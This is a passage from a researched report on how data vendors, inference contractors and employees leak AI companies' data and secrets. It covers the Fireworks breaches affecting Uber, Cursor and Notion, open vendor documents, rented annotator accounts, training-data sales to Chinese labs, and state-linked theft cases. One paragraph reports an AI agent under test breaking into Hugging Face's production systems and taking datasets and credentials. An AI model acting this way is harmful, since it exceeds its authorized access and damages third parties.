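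Fireworks said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets or training data. A month later, on 9 November, it said that the October breaches had exposed account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". An unnamed source said the second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

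Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public theft of model weights as of December 2025. The Fireworks incident, which involved incomplete models, may be close to one, depending on what "incomplete" means. It could mean copies saved during training, which usually run, although less well than the finished model. It could also mean that the intruder got only some of a model's files, in which case the model may not run at all. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) refers to unfinished weights, which fits the first meaning but may be a translator's choice. In either case, the models were probably customers' adaptations of open models. The originals are free to download, so a thief would gain only what the customers' training had added.

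*Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Fireworks found no impact on its main service for answering requests. 杨 adds that this service stores no questions or answers by default. An intruder who arrives later would therefore find no past questions or answers to copy, but one already on the machine could still read traffic as it passes. Decoy experiments have detected theft of customers' questions at other inference providers.

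Fireworks found both intrusions itself, the second on the day it happened. It brought in Unit 42, the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and temporarily switched off some features, including customers' ability to upload and download datasets themselves. It has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

The identity of the attackers is less certain, partly because the attribution comes from the victim. Fireworks says the evidence links a known criminal group to the early October breach, but according to Claims Journal, the company named no culprit for the later one. A group that only wanted to resell access to models would have had little use for billing records or datasets, but it might have copied them while looking for keys.

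### Uber's drivers

Uber's breach shows how a provider's login can open storage that belongs to the customer, though it had nothing to do with training AI. Uber had built a cloud storage area for a service provider's work and kept images of driving licences there, with text extracted from them. According to Delgado (2026), in *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor*, an intruder entered with the provider's stolen credentials. The data covered 149,346 people and included names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. The credentials did not open any other Uber system.

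Uber's security team oversaw the storage area but received no alert, because the credentials were valid. The provider told Uber about the intrusion on 9 October. Uber investigated and established four days later that the intruder had accessed personal data, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). Uber dated its notice to affected people 10 November and said it had found no misuse.

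Sources disagree on whether Uber has confirmed that the provider was Fireworks. Delgado writes that it has not, but Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* says that it has. Uber's notice does not name the provider, and TechCrunch made the identification. The dates support TechCrunch, because Uber heard from its provider on the day that, by 杨's account, Fireworks published its first bulletin.

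David, citing Uber's notice, dates the access to Uber's data to 7 October, one day after Fireworks found the misuse and began to contain it. If the provider was Fireworks, at least one stolen credential would still have worked after the discovery. Fireworks may have needed time to find every affected credential, a problem the Trivy team also had in March.

### Cursor's coding records

Cursor makes a coding tool with an AI agent that reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs tests. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area containing records of the agent's sessions, known as traces. Most dated from 2025, and all came from users who had not switched on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was permitted to train models on them.

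A trace typically contains the programmer's request, the files the agent opened, the commands it ran, the errors that came back and the changes it made. AI companies pay data vendors to produce very similar material. An AI developer can train a model to imitate successful sessions. It can also turn a session into a practice task by restoring the project to its starting point and asking a new model to do the same job. Tests from the original session may serve to grade the new model's work.

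The prices Huxiu quotes for records of people using an application give a rough idea of what it costs to commission such data. An ordinary trace is probably worth less, since many sessions are trivial or end in failure, but unlike commissioned data, ordinary traces show what programmers really ask for. If the agent was running on another company's model, the trace also contains that model's answers, which a buyer could use for distillation without opening an account with that company.

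According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attacker obtained the key after Fireworks exposed it, then used it to copy data from the storage area. The traces belonged to fewer than 0.05% of users. This percentage is a poor guide to the volume of training data taken, because one heavy user can produce thousands of sessions. Still, the theft seems too narrow to have given a competitor anything close to Cursor's full collection.

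The attacker's next steps relied on credentials in the traces. An agent that opens a settings file may copy a password from it into the trace. Cursor had removed credentials from most of the traces but missed some, and exposed the credentials of less than 0.01% of its customers. Some of the missed credentials gave access to online tools that Cursor used, so they may have come from its own employees' sessions.

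The attacker used those tools to reach archived source code, customer support messages, summaries of some conversations with the agent, and further credentials that users had sent to the support team. On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Anthropic did not publish the copy, and the attack did not exploit any weakness in its product.

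As in the Mercor chain, one theft supplied the credentials for the next. A key that gave read-only access to old records led, within a few steps, to malware offered under the name of a leading AI company. The key's permissions stopped the attacker from altering the records but could not limit what the attacker learned from them.

Cursor says its monitoring systems detected the intrusion and that the attacker never reached the separate system from which it ships its main application. Cursor cancelled Fireworks' key, replaced every credential used in its internal systems and moved its AI traffic to other providers. It also restricted more of its credentials to work only from their intended network location. It last saw attacker activity on 1 November and blocked that attempt.

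Cursor blames Fireworks for exposing the key but accepts part of the responsibility, since the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate". Cursor does not say when the attacker copied the traces. The key could have been among those stolen from evaluation jobs in early October, or the attacker could have found it in the later intrusion. David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion led to the losses at Uber, Cursor and Notion.

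If the thief had the key by 6 October, cancelling it promptly might have prevented everything that followed at Cursor. If the key leaked on 24 October, Cursor had only five days before the malicious extension appeared.

### Notion's chat transcripts

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had sent Fireworks transcripts of its customers' conversations with Notion AI. Fireworks sorted them by subject so that customers could see how their staff used AI. It also ran open models for Notion's product. The intruders reached the transcripts in Fireworks' systems, and Notion had no logs of its own to check.

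Notion therefore learned of the loss in stages, according to its *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). On 2 November Fireworks reported that intruders had accessed a small set of data. Notion found that this was artificial test data and concluded that no customer data was involved. It disconnected Fireworks by the next morning anyway, and on 4 November it deleted everything stored there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have accessed customer data after all, and two days later it confirmed the final set of accessed data. Notion contacted the affected customers on 9 November.

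Fireworks gave Notion the affected data for analysis four days after Notion had deleted its files, so a copy must have survived, perhaps as evidence for the investigation. The copy was useful in this case, but a customer that deletes files held by a contractor cannot assume that no copies remain.

The transcripts came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, the areas that customers use to organise their work. Most carried no label showing who had written them or which workspace they came from. Notion still advises affected customers to treat the contents as exposed and to replace any password they pasted into a chat. This is sensible because people often name their employer, a colleague or a project, and those names stay in the text after the label is removed.

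The transcripts have some value to a thief of AI technology as examples of what office workers ask a model to do. They are less informative than Cursor's traces because they leave out the results of the tools the AI used, so someone training on them would see what the AI told the user but not all the information it worked from.

### Mixpanel, which held very little

OpenAI used Mixpanel, a web analytics company, to record how visitors used the site where developers manage their access to OpenAI's models. A breach at Mixpanel in November 2025 exposed no models, training data or credentials.

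An attacker entered part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). In the notice, OpenAI does not explain how the attacker did this. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. It did not include conversations, requests to models, passwords, keys or payment details.

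Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI told the public the next day and ended its use of Mixpanel. It also announced wider security reviews and stricter requirements for its other vendors. The facts are mostly undisputed, but OpenAI had to correct its description of the victims, which at first mentioned only users of its developer service. On 19 December it added that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users.

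The stolen list is still of some use to a thief because it identifies people with OpenAI developer accounts, many of whom probably hold keys that their employers pay for. A phishing message with the right name and account identifier is more convincing, and OpenAI warned its users to expect such messages. But the thief would still have to trick someone, whereas the key stolen from Fireworks gave immediate access to Cursor's storage.

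### Hugging Face and an intruder that was not a thief

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that anyone can download. In July 2026 an AI agent, an OpenAI model under test, broke into part of its production systems and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent carried out the attack from start to finish. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI, and found no evidence of tampering with the public models. On 16 July it was still checking whether partners' or customers' data was affected.

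Whatever the intent, Hugging Face had to investigate the same access and secure the same credentials as it would after a criminal attack. The incident also shows that an AI company's tests can lead to a break-in at a hosting firm, which reverses the usual direction of risk.

### What the cases have in common

Code from the French developer Mistral also leaked in May and September 2026, but those leaks would belong with these cases only if they turned out to have come through a supplier.

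| Case | What the contractor or host held | Way in | What the intruder got | Who noticed | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through an unnamed vendor | Access to Claude models | Reportedly a contractor's access and a guessed address | Use of Mythos | A source told Bloomberg | Exact method; what the group did |
| Uber, reportedly through Fireworks | Credentials for Uber's storage | Stolen provider credentials | Licence data on 149,346 people | The provider | Whether Uber has confirmed the provider |
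| Cursor, through Fireworks | A key to Cursor's storage | Key exposed at Fireworks | Coding traces, then credentials and archived code | Cursor's monitoring | When the key leaked |
| Notion, through Fireworks | Chat transcripts | Intrusion at Fireworks | Transcripts from under 1% of workspaces | Fireworks | Which intrusion exposed them |
| OpenAI, through Mixpanel | Usage records and contact details | Unexplained access to Mixpanel | Customers' contact details | Mixpanel | How the attacker entered |
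| Hugging Face | Internal datasets, credentials and public models | An AI agent's attack on production systems | Access to datasets and credentials | Hugging Face | Whether the agent reached partners' data |

Access legitimately granted to a contractor was central to the Mythos, Uber and Cursor cases. Software that looks for break-ins does little against an intruder who logs in with valid credentials, which is why Uber's team received no alert. Cursor did notice something, but only after the attacker had moved from the traces to the company's internal tools, if its account follows the order of events. An alarm for unusual behaviour, such as a vendor suddenly copying a year of records, might have alerted both companies sooner, provided the attackers copied enough to stand out.

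The customers also depended heavily on what their contractors told them and when. Notion received its first warning nine days after the second Fireworks intrusion, and the warning was incomplete. Fireworks' first bulletin and OpenAI's first notice were also too narrow. Early notices can be incomplete without anyone concealing anything, because investigators learn more as they work. Early statements about what an intruder did not reach are therefore weak evidence, and a customer who waits for a final list before replacing keys gives the thief more time.

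None of these intruders is known to have taken the finished weights of a leading model. This is only partly reassuring, because most of the contractors probably never held such weights. Their losses depended largely on what their customers had given them. Mixpanel lost contact details, and Fireworks lost keys that gave access to other companies' systems. Cursor was the exception, because it unknowingly shared passwords when it shared old training records.

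## Leaks and sales that needed no break-in

In the summer of 2025, journalists were able to read instructions that data vendors had written for workers on Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic projects, because two of the largest vendors had left the files open on the internet. Workers can also expose instructions by lending someone a login. Chinese labs can lawfully buy some of the same kinds of training material from American vendors.

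### Documents left open

Scale AI ran part of its client work through Google Docs. Business Insider found dozens of Scale's documents open to anyone who had the link, according to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025). The documents contained confidential training material for Meta, Google and xAI, along with email addresses and details of workers' pay.

Open links are convenient for a company with thousands of short-term workers. A project manager can send everyone the same link and never has to update a list of who may read the file. But the link keeps working after a worker leaves the project, and it works for anyone the worker forwards it to.

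Outsiders could also edit some of the files. Someone could have changed a grading rule, and workers would have scored answers by the altered version until a colleague noticed. Nobody has reported that this happened.

Scale said it was investigating and had stopped its users from sharing documents publicly. There was no sign that the open files had led to a breach, but this is only mildly reassuring because people can usually read an openly shared document without identifying themselves. The discovery came weeks after Meta bought its stake in Scale. Google reportedly feared the stake would expose its methods, but anyone with the right link could already read some of Google's material.

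Scale's competitor Surge AI made a similar mistake. Blum (2025) found for Inc. magazine that Surge had left safety guidelines for its workers open to the public. The guidelines covered subjects such as medical advice, hate speech and violence, and Surge had last updated them in July 2024, according to Futurism. Workers were to mark claims that AI would take over the world as unrelated to safety. Someone trying to get forbidden answers out of a model could use such a document to learn where graders drew the line. But the document was a year old when Inc. found it, so the rules may have changed.

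Within days, Business Insider reported on a second Surge document, a spreadsheet of websites for people working on Anthropic's Claude models. Workers could use Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine but had to avoid the New York Times and Reddit, according to an extract in *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI* (Price, 2025). The spreadsheet named more than 120 permitted sites and more than 50 banned ones. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports that the spreadsheet stayed in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed it out.

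The list would have been of little use to a competitor, which could easily identify reputable sources such as Harvard on its own. It was more awkward for Anthropic legally. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and Morningstar, all on the permitted list, told Business Insider they had no agreement allowing Anthropic to train on their data, according to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*. Other project documents were probably more useful to a rival. They showed that Surge was working to make Claude sound more human, avoid offensive statements and cite documents more accurately. A competitor could infer that Anthropic was dissatisfied with Claude in those areas, at least when it ordered the work.

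Anthropic said that Surge had created the spreadsheet without Anthropic's involvement and that it had not known the file existed. If so, the spreadsheet would not have appeared in even a careful record of everything Anthropic sent to Surge. Vendors write their own working documents based on a client's requirements, and these can reveal what the client wants even when the client wrote none of them.

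Scale's fix was to turn off public sharing. This takes almost no effort and would have prevented all of these discoveries if the vendors had done it earlier, but it doesn't stop people with authorized access from leaking or selling material.

### Rented accounts

Some workers let other people use their accounts. A vendor may restrict a project to people in certain countries or with certain qualifications. Someone who qualifies can open an account, pass the checks, and then either sell the login or let another person do the work for a share of the pay.

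Most people who rent an account probably just want the work. Futurism describes data labellers in countries such as the Philippines, Pakistan, Kenya and India as mostly overworked and underpaid, so they have reason to pay for a login that gives them access to better-paid projects. But someone who wanted to read a lab's instructions could rent an account too.

Identity checks miss sold or rented accounts because the identity is real. The vendor compares a face with a passport when the account opens, and they match, but someone else may be using the account a month later. Repeating the check would catch some buyers, but an account holder who has only rented out the account can come back and pass it again. The account holder can also help someone else pass a location check. Poor work might give a renter away, but a vendor has little reason to investigate an account that delivers good work on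 time.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of traded accounts. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the data trade from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports a related practice in China, where experts lend their names to projects. It also describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the price fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan per item. Workers labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest. The client in such a chain does not know who is reading its instructions. The article's evidence is about Chinese subcontracting, so it is little help in estimating how many accounts at American vendors have changed hands.

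Even a small trade in accounts could expose a project, because everyone on it usually needs the same instructions. Suppose a project has 200 workers and 1% of all accounts are used by someone other than the person who registered them. If those accounts are spread at random, the chance that the project includes at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The 1% is invented, and very few renters would care about the instructions, but a foreign lab that did would need only one account.

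That account would show the buyer the project's instructions, the tasks assigned to the worker and, on some projects, answers from an unreleased model. It might also give access to the chat group where workers discuss unclear rules, which can be more revealing than the rules themselves. The buyer would not see the vendor's other projects, the finished dataset or what the lab did with it. But someone with accounts on many projects over several months could infer fairly well what a lab was trying to improve. There seems to be no public case of a foreign lab or government buying an annotator's account for this purpose. Such a purchase would be hard to detect, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that it does not happen.

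### What Chinese labs buy from American vendors

Chinese labs can simply order the training data they want. In August 2026 Forbes reported that American vendors did business with Chinese labs while also working for leading American ones. King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, names four: Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing. In November the newsletter ChinaTalk added Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible, according to EconoTimes. ChinaTalk cautioned that the kind of work and the strength of the evidence varied by company, so a vendor on the list did not necessarily sell practice environments.

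The most specific evidence concerns Mercor. Forbes described messages that suggested purchase arrangements between Mercor and an Alibaba employee, but did not identify the product. ChinaTalk then reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. According to Куликова, Mercor's head confirmed in December that the company had Chinese clients.

Mercor has also published figures on how much such material can help a Chinese model. Its specialists wrote 1,928 tasks and used them to train a version of Qwen3.5, one of Alibaba's models. On a separate test of 480 problems, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned, a lab would pay roughly $400,000 to $3.9 million for a set of that size. Mercor's guide does not mention a sale to Alibaba, and the experiment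 would not have required one, because anyone can download the model. Mercor made the test itself and has an interest in showing that its data works.

In January, SemiAnalysis wrote that it believed Surge had sold training environments to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these "played a huge part" in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. This is an analyst's judgement. Testing the environments' effect would require training the same models without them, which only the labs could do.

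The sales might be more dangerous if they included environments for hacking or biology. ChinaTalk raised this possibility but did not show that any reported sale included either. It also pointed out that practising ordinary programming does not necessarily teach a model to attack computers.

### How large the trade is

Forbes got its figure of $500 million a year for China's six biggest labs from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The executives should know what their own companies spend, but they may have been guessing about the other four.

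Chinese reporting suggests a smaller market. 虎嗅网 puts China's core budget for high-end training data at no more than about 2 billion yuan (a little under $300 million). Both figures could be right if the $500 million includes a lot of simpler labelling, which Forbes's category covers, or if the Chinese figure leaves out purchases abroad. Otherwise, the American estimate is too high. It almost certainly overstates the trade in advanced training environments.

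Mercor's share appears small. Its head says Chinese clients account for less than 1% of revenue. *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), gives about 2% for the second quarter of 2026. The figures could differ because they cover different periods or because Mercor's other sales rose rapidly. At the annualised revenue of $2 billion reported in June, 1% would be $20 million and 2% $40 million. If the $500 million estimate is correct, more than 90% of the money goes to other vendors, most of which have published nothing about their Chinese sales.

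A small percentage of Mercor's revenue can still buy a lot of data. Even at $2,000 per task, $20 million pays for 10,000 tasks, about five times as many as Mercor used in the Qwen experiment. The percentage may also grow. The Information reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese developers as clients.

*Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) cites an estimate that each leading AI lab spends about $1 billion a year on data annotation. Together, the six Chinese labs would be spending half as much with American vendors as one leading lab spent on data in 2025.

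### Whether one client's methods reach another

The dispute over these sales is largely about what the vendor is selling. A vendor that makes new tasks for a Chinese lab is selling its own work, but it may have learned how to make them from American clients. Hovde, policy director at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that successful vendors work so closely with labs that they learn a great deal about the labs' models and which abilities the labs want to improve.

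According to Dagher, a lab runs an experiment, finds what its model still cannot do and returns to the vendor for new tasks or better grading. After years of this, a few vendors hold much of the know-how. Dagher uses this to show how valuable the vendors are, but it also means that part of what they sell to a Chinese lab may have come from working with American labs.

Suppose Larch, the invented lab from the lease example, discovers that its model earns high scores by writing very long answers. Its vendor, Quill, repairs the grader so that length no longer helps. A year later Quill builds an insurance environment for a lab in Beijing, and its engineers avoid the same mistake without copying any of Larch's files. The Beijing lab, a competitor, benefits from a discovery that Larch paid for. Whether Quill has done anything wrong depends on the contract. Under terms like Innodata's, which let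 the vendor keep improvements to its general methods, it probably has not.

Vendors can reuse software more directly. Barber and Denain found that one imitation of a program such as Excel may support hundreds of tasks. A vendor can therefore sell it to several labs and write different tasks for each. ChinaTalk reported that vendors may adapt or reuse environments, and Forbes described standard datasets that they can offer to many buyers. Forbes also reported that ready-made data may save Chinese labs time testing training methods, which suggests buyers get some of the benefit of earlier experiments along with the data.

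Some data companies in China reuse material more deliberately, according to 虎嗅网. They create tests for ranking models, then sell labs training packages drawn from the same source as the test questions. It also reports that vendors steal data. These practices concern the Chinese market, and no public evidence shows an American vendor giving a Chinese lab another client's confidential instructions.

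General know-how therefore probably passes from American labs to Chinese ones through shared vendors, but it hasn't been proven that confidential files do. Know-how is much harder to trace, because a grader that avoids a known mistake looks like good engineering, whereas a leaked file might contain a recognisable sentence.

A company could also obtain the know-how by buying a stake in the vendor. Hovde warns that foreign investors in American data companies could gain access to valuable datasets and trade secrets. Google's reaction to Meta's stake in Scale shows that American labs take this risk seriously even when the investor is American.

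### Should the United States restrict the sales?

Dagher makes the fullest case for a ban. High-quality training data is scarce and takes experts and computing power to make. For one set of tests, Mercor assembled 256 professionals with an average of almost 13 years' experience, and each spent five to ten days building simulated companies. Four American firms hold more than 75% of the market, by one industry count. China's industry is weak, so Chinese labs would struggle to replace these suppliers. Even where they could, they would have to use computing power and labour that they now save.

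Dagher proposes barring direct sales to listed Chinese developers and requiring vendors to establish who owns any other customer and what it plans to train. The rule would exempt publicly available datasets. It should be easier to enforce than a rule covering a chatbot's millions of users, because vendors have only a handful of large customers.

Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican, wants vendors to choose between the US government and Chinese companies that the Pentagon has linked to China's military. He objects to American firms that "package up our best human expertise" for such companies. Another report warned in October that the sales endangered national security, according to *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026).

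McCaul's condition would affect some vendors more than others. Mercor reportedly won a government contract in July and could easily give up 1 or 2% of its revenue. According to 观察者网, Surge has had only small contracts with the US Army and Air Force, so it might prefer to keep its Chinese customers. Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing did not answer the New York Post's questions about McCaul's criticism. 观察者网 presents the proposal as American politicians extending their restrictions from chips to data and refusing to tolerate even a trivial amount of trade.

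A more serious objection is that Chinese labs would find other suppliers. The Australian company Appen increasingly serves Chinese model builders, according to Palazzolo, and an American rule might not reach it. Chinese investors are also backing local data companies. 虎嗅网 reports that some of them are already valued at $2 billion to $2.5 billion, less than a year after they were founded. A ban would give these companies customers who now buy from their American competitors. Hovde, who also worries about leaks to China, warns against ceding control of the global market to competitors and would let American vendors make deals with most foreign partners.

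Dagher's argument is probably the stronger one for now. The padding and subcontracting that 虎嗅网 describes suggest that Chinese vendors cannot yet match the best American ones, so a ban would slow Chinese labs and raise their costs. The ban would have less effect as Chinese vendors improved, and their high valuations suggest that investors expect this improvement. The length of the delay can only be guessed at, because nobody has measured how much American data has improved Chinese models.

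The Chinese government seems to have similar worries about its own data. Dagher cites reports that the commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, about limiting transfers of key training data abroad.

### What is still worth stealing

The lawful market makes some thefts less useful. A Chinese lab that wants a model to handle spreadsheets can order suitable tasks from a vendor, have it fix any that fail, and order more later. Stolen tasks may be far cheaper, but they come with no support and could bring a lawsuit. For a lab that can afford to buy, theft mainly saves money. The theft of such tasks from an American lab therefore does not necessarily give its rivals an ability they could not have gained otherwise.

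An AI lab cannot lawfully buy a competitor's confidential instructions, access to its unreleased models, or data the competitor has paid to keep exclusive, so these are the assets it would have most reason to steal. Labs pay extra for exclusive deals partly to keep the data from competitors, but that exclusivity also makes the vendor's copy more tempting to steal.

Restricting sales would move more data into this category, because a lab in Beijing that could no longer order American environments would have more reason to steal them, rent a worker's account or rely on distillation. A ban could still be justified, since stolen data is harder to get in quantity and comes without the vendor's help. But vendors would become more attractive targets as soon as the ban took effect, and a company that left its clients' instructions in open documents in 2025 may not be ready for that.

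## State actors: court records and intelligence reports

No public court case seems to prove that a state stole an AI company's secrets through one of the company's contractors. The closest is an American prosecution over North Koreans who took remote jobs under false names and allegedly copied files from a maker of AI equipment. Intelligence agencies and security companies make broader accusations against China, but outsiders can check little of the evidence.

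### North Korean workers on American payrolls

In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges over a scheme in which North Korean IT workers used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. The scheme ran from about 2021 to October 2024.

A worker applied under an American's name. Helpers in the United States set up shell companies, with websites and bank accounts, so the workers appeared to come from real American businesses. The employer then sent a work laptop to an American address, where a helper plugged it in and attached a device that let the worker see the screen and use the keyboard and mouse from abroad. The employer saw its own laptop connecting from an American home. Investigators call a house full of these laptops a laptop farm. In June 2025 the FBI searched 21 known or suspected farms in 14 states and seized about 137 laptops.

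One of the employers was a California-based defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Prosecutors allege that between about 19 January and 2 April 2024, someone overseas accessed the company's laptop and files without authorisation. The stolen material included technical data covered by US export controls on military technology. Prosecutors do not describe the data further or mention any AI model or training data.

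This company was not a vendor to an AI lab, so the case is only indirect evidence about the labs' vendors. But the same method would work well against them, because data vendors hire people they never meet. Many labellers also work on their own computers, so an impostor might need only a stolen identity and an American internet connection, and no hosted laptop. If Lapsus$ really took passports and interview videos from Mercor, those files would help an impostor pass another vendor's checks.

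The North Korean scheme seems aimed more at earning wages than at collecting secrets. It brought in more than $5 million from more than 100 companies, or very roughly $50,000 per company. But the Justice Department says such workers have also copied employers' data and used it for extortion. In a separate case in Georgia, prosecutors accuse two North Koreans of working for cryptocurrency businesses for about nine and fifteen months before stealing about $915,000. One of them had also recommended a third North Korean, whom the employer hired. A data vendor that recruits through its workers' contacts could hire a group of infiltrators the same way. It would have less time to detect them, because a labeller may see the client's instructions on the first day.

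Two Americans who helped the scheme, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, were sentenced in April 2026 to 108 and 92 months in prison respectively, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Both had pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit fraud and launder money, and Kejia Wang also to conspiring to commit identity theft. Neither plea covered the defence contractor's files, so no court has tested the claims about them. It is also unclear whether anyone in the North Korean government asked for the files or what became of them.

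Background checks are a limited defence against this kind of scheme. According to a charging document reported by CIO Dive, another helper, in California, was serving in the US military and held a Secret security clearance.

### Chip secrets and a supplier's employee

Taiwanese courts have dealt more fully with a theft by a supplier's employee. TSMC makes advanced chips for Nvidia and other designers, using some equipment from Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company. Chen Li-ming was an engineer at TSMC before he joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. While working there, he obtained secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process from former colleagues, according to Taipei Times (2026). Prosecutors said that Tokyo Electron used the secrets to improve its etching machines and win an order from TSMC.

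From August 2023, Chen asked engineers who still worked at TSMC to open internal files on their work laptops, and he photographed the screens with a phone, according to *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, didn't have permission to use the database, so he borrowed the login of a colleague who did not know what it was for.

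Photographing a screen leaves no copied file for security software to detect. TSMC's logs would mostly have recorded valid accounts opening documents. The company noticed irregularities and filed a complaint in July 2025, almost two years after the first requests.

In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison and the three TSMC engineers to six, three and two years. It also ordered Tokyo Electron to pay NT$150 million (about US$4.8 million), two-thirds of it as compensation to TSMC, but suspended the penalty for three years. Prosecutors had found that the supplier's cloud storage still contained TSMC's technology. The Supreme Court rejected appeals from Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh on 30 July, making their sentences final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

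Chen was convicted under Taiwan's National Security Act, which applied because some of the secrets belonged to technology that Taiwan considers critical. The court did not find that he was working for a foreign state. AFP's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that the court concluded he wanted to do well in his new job.

Chen relied on people who knew him, not on any access that TSMC had given its supplier. Similarly, an AI company that limits what it sends to a data vendor could still lose its methods if one of its former researchers joined the vendor and kept asking old colleagues for help.

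### Linwei Ding, an employee

Linwei Ding was convicted of stealing AI secrets from Google, where he worked as a software engineer. The theft involved no contractor. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The secrets concerned the supercomputing systems that Google uses for AI.

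In 2023 Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. Prosecutors said documents showed plans to reproduce and upgrade Google's computing platform for China's needs, according to Business Today (2026). Ding had also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government.

The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that in January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts. Seven were for stealing trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which requires that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

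Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August, about seven months after the verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The seven trade-secret convictions stood. In September Ding received a prison sentence one day short of a year and an order to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports an additional fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500.

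In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). The sanctions do not restore the link to the Chinese state that Chhabria rejected, because the State Department can impose them without persuading a jury and Hess describes the apparent beneficiaries of the theft as Chinese firms. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing the remaining convictions.

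The verdict that supported calling Ding a proven Chinese spy no longer stands. His remaining convictions show that an employee could move thousands of pages out of Google over about a year. Better vendor security would not have protected the designs for Google's computing systems, because a labelling vendor would probably never have held them.

### Who ends up in court

Employees such as Ding are much easier to prosecute than foreign spies. The employer knows their names and has records of what they opened, and the police can arrest them. Theft by a foreign intelligence service reaches trial only if the victim notices and reports it, and if prosecutors can then arrest someone and present their evidence in public. In the Massachusetts case over North Korean workers, prosecutors charged ten people and convicted two, both of whom lived in New Jersey. As of April 2026, the other eight were still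 at large.

The lack of convictions for state theft through AI contractors is weak evidence that such theft is rare. Suppose each theft had a 2% chance of leading to a conviction. If states had carried out 20 thefts, the chance of seeing no convictions would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With 200 thefts, it would be less than 2%. The 2% figure is invented, and recent thefts may not have had time to reach a court. Still, the lack of convictions can be evidence against a very large number of thefts, but it does not show whether there were a few or none.

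Prosecutions can also end without establishing what happened. The Justice Department accused a group of Chinese steel companies of stealing DuPont's secrets for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. The case reached trial after 15 years, and the department dropped it within days, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*.

Most thefts never reach court, but a contested trial tests an accusation better than a press release does. Prosecutors in the Ding case had documents, an 11-day trial and a jury on their side, and they still could not sustain the claim that he acted for China. Many public attributions to states have never been tested in a comparable way.

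### Campaigns attributed to states

Court records and intelligence reports provide good evidence that states break into contractors' systems to reach their customers, though mostly outside AI. During the 2010s, the Chinese group APT10 broke into managed service providers, which run other companies' computer systems. A provider's administrators can log in to many clients' networks, so one intrusion could give the group access to all of them. In December 2018, the United States charged two alleged members and accused them of working with China's Ministry of State Security. Neither is known to have stood trial.

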